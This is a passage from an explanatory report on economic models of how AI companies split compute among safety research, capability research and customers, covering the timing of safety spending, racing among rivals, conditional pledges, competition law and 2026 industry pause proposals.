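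Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes society to the dangers of each level for longer. In Gan's baseline, a unit of safety compute reduces danger 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from elsewhere.

Customers still lose something in that case, because better models reach them later. They may also wait longer for more compute, because the company needs chips for capability research until development is complete. If all those chips can then serve customers, customers' share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent. They therefore lose a great deal with each month of delay, and it is better to take compute for safety from their share during development. If none of the chips can serve customers, they lose much less from a delay, and capability research should give up some compute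 too. Capability research should contribute when customers' share after completion is below about 63.5 percent.

It also depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. Gan's baseline assumes that quadrupling customers' compute only doubles its value to them. If the value rises more slowly than that, customers lose more when the company takes compute from them, because what they keep is scarcer and more valuable. Capability research should then bring higher returns. Gan cites estimates of how customers respond to prices that support a slower rise, but they cover only short-run responses.

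A competing company would also have to consider that customers who lose service may move to a rival for good.

### Starting early and fixing the share in advance

Gan finds that the timing of safety research matters as much as where its compute comes from. In the table, capability research always gets 50 percent of compute, and the extra safety research uses compute that would otherwise serve customers. Customers lose the same amount of service in each of the last three rows.

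| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8 percent for the first 12 months, then 5 percent | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps, from over a third down to 5 percent by about month 15 | 51.0% |

Early safety research helps more because its lessons reduce the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less when a given share of compute goes to safety research early on, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are less useful. The benefit would be smaller if lessons from early models did not apply to later ones. Gan assumes in the baseline that these lessons keep their full value.

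The probabilities in the table depend on assumptions about risk. Gan takes the initial risk of 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent, which is also the group's judgement. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, the twelve-step plan reduces it to 14 percent. The comparison between early and late research is more informative than any of these probabilities.

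A regulator or company may have to choose what share of compute to give safety research before it knows how well that research works. Gan tests this with 13 sets of assumptions, ten of which assume that safety research does nothing to advance capability. In those ten, if customers give up the same amount of service as in the table, a constant split chosen in advance leaves the risk at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best constant split chosen with full knowledge. The uncertainty hardly matters because the regulator already knows how much service customers will lose under each split, and the ranking of the splits barely changes from one set of assumptions to another.

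Spillover, where safety research also speeds up capability research, changes this result because a given safety share then delays development less and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this could choose more safety research, and choosing in advance can leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher when customers can use all the freed chips.

The finding that a fixed share barely worsens results is limited, because Gan compares constant splits only with other constant splits. The second and third rows of the table differ by more than five points, so a pledge to keep one share throughout can noticeably worsen results even when the company knows exactly how safety research works. A company could instead promise to start with a high share and lower it on a published schedule.

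Such a schedule may also be easier to keep, because it requires the most at the beginning and less when the company's *d* is lowest. If compute spending quadruples in a year, a quarter of compute rises from $10 billion to $40 billion, and by then the race may be closer to its end. Outsiders would have to verify the early research, because the company could otherwise skip it and do only the smaller amount required later.

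### When only one company holds back

That model has a single company and no rivals that respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the same development period. Each chooses how much compute to give capability research, while safety stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three, and finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

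A company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces danger enough. Write *V* for the reduction in cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period. With *N* companies, the requirement is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month. A rule that bound all three would require only *r*, or 0.25 percent, because nobody would gain a lead and the rule would count the danger to everyone.

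| Situation | Capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50 percent each | 75% |
| One company cuts to 0.06 percent | 35 percent at each rival | 57% |
| A rule holds all three to 0.06 percent | 0.06 percent each | 6% |
| All give safety 25 percent, but still race | 75 percent each | 54% |

A company that nearly stops its own capability research achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that would result if every company had to do the same. Its rivals slow down in this case, but after a smaller cut they might speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to the rest of each company's value. Gan is therefore less confident than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow a company that restrains itself.

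A higher safety share also makes racing safer, and companies respond by racing harder. In the last row, they have no compute left for customers. This is possible only because Gan leaves revenue during the period out of the companies' goals, whereas a real company needs its customers' money. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for customers would prevent this response, but a safety minimum alone would not.

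Gan's numbers don't measure how much competition drives the actual race, because Gan assumes that racing companies give capability research 50 percent of their compute and chooses *κ* to produce that result. The gap in risk between racing and the common rule has two causes, the prize for speed and each company's disregard for the danger to its rivals. If the race carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, removing the prize closes between 20 and 69 percent of the gap, depending on whether one removes it before or after the other cause.

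Under a more modest pledge, one company might move 15 percent of its compute from capability research to safety, cutting research from 50 to 35 percent. The same formulas suggest that it would finish about two months later and that its chance of winning would fall from 33 to 30 percent if its rivals did not react. Breaking the pledge would then gain the company about $17 billion over the whole race if winning were worth $500 billion, and about $67 billion if winning were worth $2 trillion. *G* therefore depends on how much the company expects to earn by coming first, and leaders who expect the winner to dominate the economy will find almost any pledge expensive.

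### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company can reduce its risk of falling behind by promising to hold back only if others do. Anthropic took this approach in June 2026 when it proposed that leading developers create a way to slow down or pause together, according to Fudan University. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, OpenAI replied that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

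In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and Pachocki. In September, Amodei proposed a plan that included limits on the pace of AI progress, and Altman and Elon Musk also said that development should slow. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The limits on pace in Amodei's plan, however, would depend on other companies and governments.

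This roughly fits the condition for keeping a pledge. A company loses little by admitting evaluators compared with slowing down, so it can promise to admit them even if its rivals don't. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that requires internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limits on speed, and Gan expects companies to keep racing as fast as before, though the audits could still lower the risk.

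A conditional pledge can work because rivals cause part of the loss *L* when they respond to a breach by breaking the pledge too. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year if both keep a pledge and $6 billion if both break it. If only one breaks it, that company earns $12 billion and the other earns $3 billion. Breaking the pledge gains a company $2 billion in the first year but costs it $4 billion in every later year if its rival finds out and breaks the pledge too. With a 50 percent chance of detection, both keep the pledge as long as *d* is at least 0.5, even if no customer or regulator cares.

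*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would restrain themselves without government intervention. Each can change its speed at any time, while safety advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. The companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing cannot last because each has too much to lose. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A conditional pledge could matter most in this middle range, by changing those expectations.

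Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose once and use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, companies can use what they learn to respond when a rival speeds up. Leading AI companies make such decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. Their model supports showing rivals one's capabilities as well as one's compute.

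A conditional pledge also needs to survive mistakes. If auditors wrongly accuse each of two companies in 5 percent of quarters, there is a 34 percent chance of at least one false accusation in a year. A pledge that ends at the first accusation would probably not last three years. The companies could instead agree that if one violates the pledge, the other may reduce its safety share for one quarter, after which both return to the original share.

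### Competition law, outsiders and self-interest

Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. Lawfare explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, applies to agreements, so a company that pauses alone raises little concern. The risk grows as companies commit more firmly to one another. In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. This scheme would be legally riskier if the companies bound themselves in advance than if each decided for itself whether to pause.

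Companies that agreed on a joint minimum for safety compute would have to take that compute from other uses. If they agreed to serve fewer customers, the agreement might look like an ordinary restriction of supply, which tends to raise prices. Taking the compute from capability research would avoid that but delay better products. Gan notes that US guidance weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and safety standards instead of banning them outright. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety. If a law set the minimum, companies would not need an agreement with one another.

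Companies that don't sign are a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Amodei replies that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up relatively little strategic advantage. That seems plausible for a modest pledge. If the leading companies were a year ahead and each moved 15 percent of its compute from capability research to safety, the two-month delay in Gan's model would still leave them about ten months ahead, but a long pause could use up the whole lead.

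The wording of a pledge can also let companies that haven't signed it weaken it. Suppose two companies each give 20 percent of their compute to safety, a third gives 2 percent, and the first two promise to match the average of their rivals. Those two would cut their shares to 11 percent, then to 6.5, then to 4.25, and approach 2, without either breaking its promise. They could avoid this by matching only other signatories, or by setting a minimum that applies whatever anyone else does.

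Critics suspect that companies calling for common rules want to hold back their competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests that Amodei proposes, and that restricting open-source models would hurt smaller firms. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big US companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

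A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a rule that would also make everyone safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies may want common limits because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A rule's details show more about whom it favours. A test that costs every developer $10 million is a much heavier burden for a small developer than a large one, while a minimum share of compute requires more from companies that have more. But even a minimum share can favour the company that proposes it. A 5 percent minimum would require no change from a company that already gives safety 6 percent of its compute, while a rival at 1 percent would have to move another 4 percent of its chips to safety.
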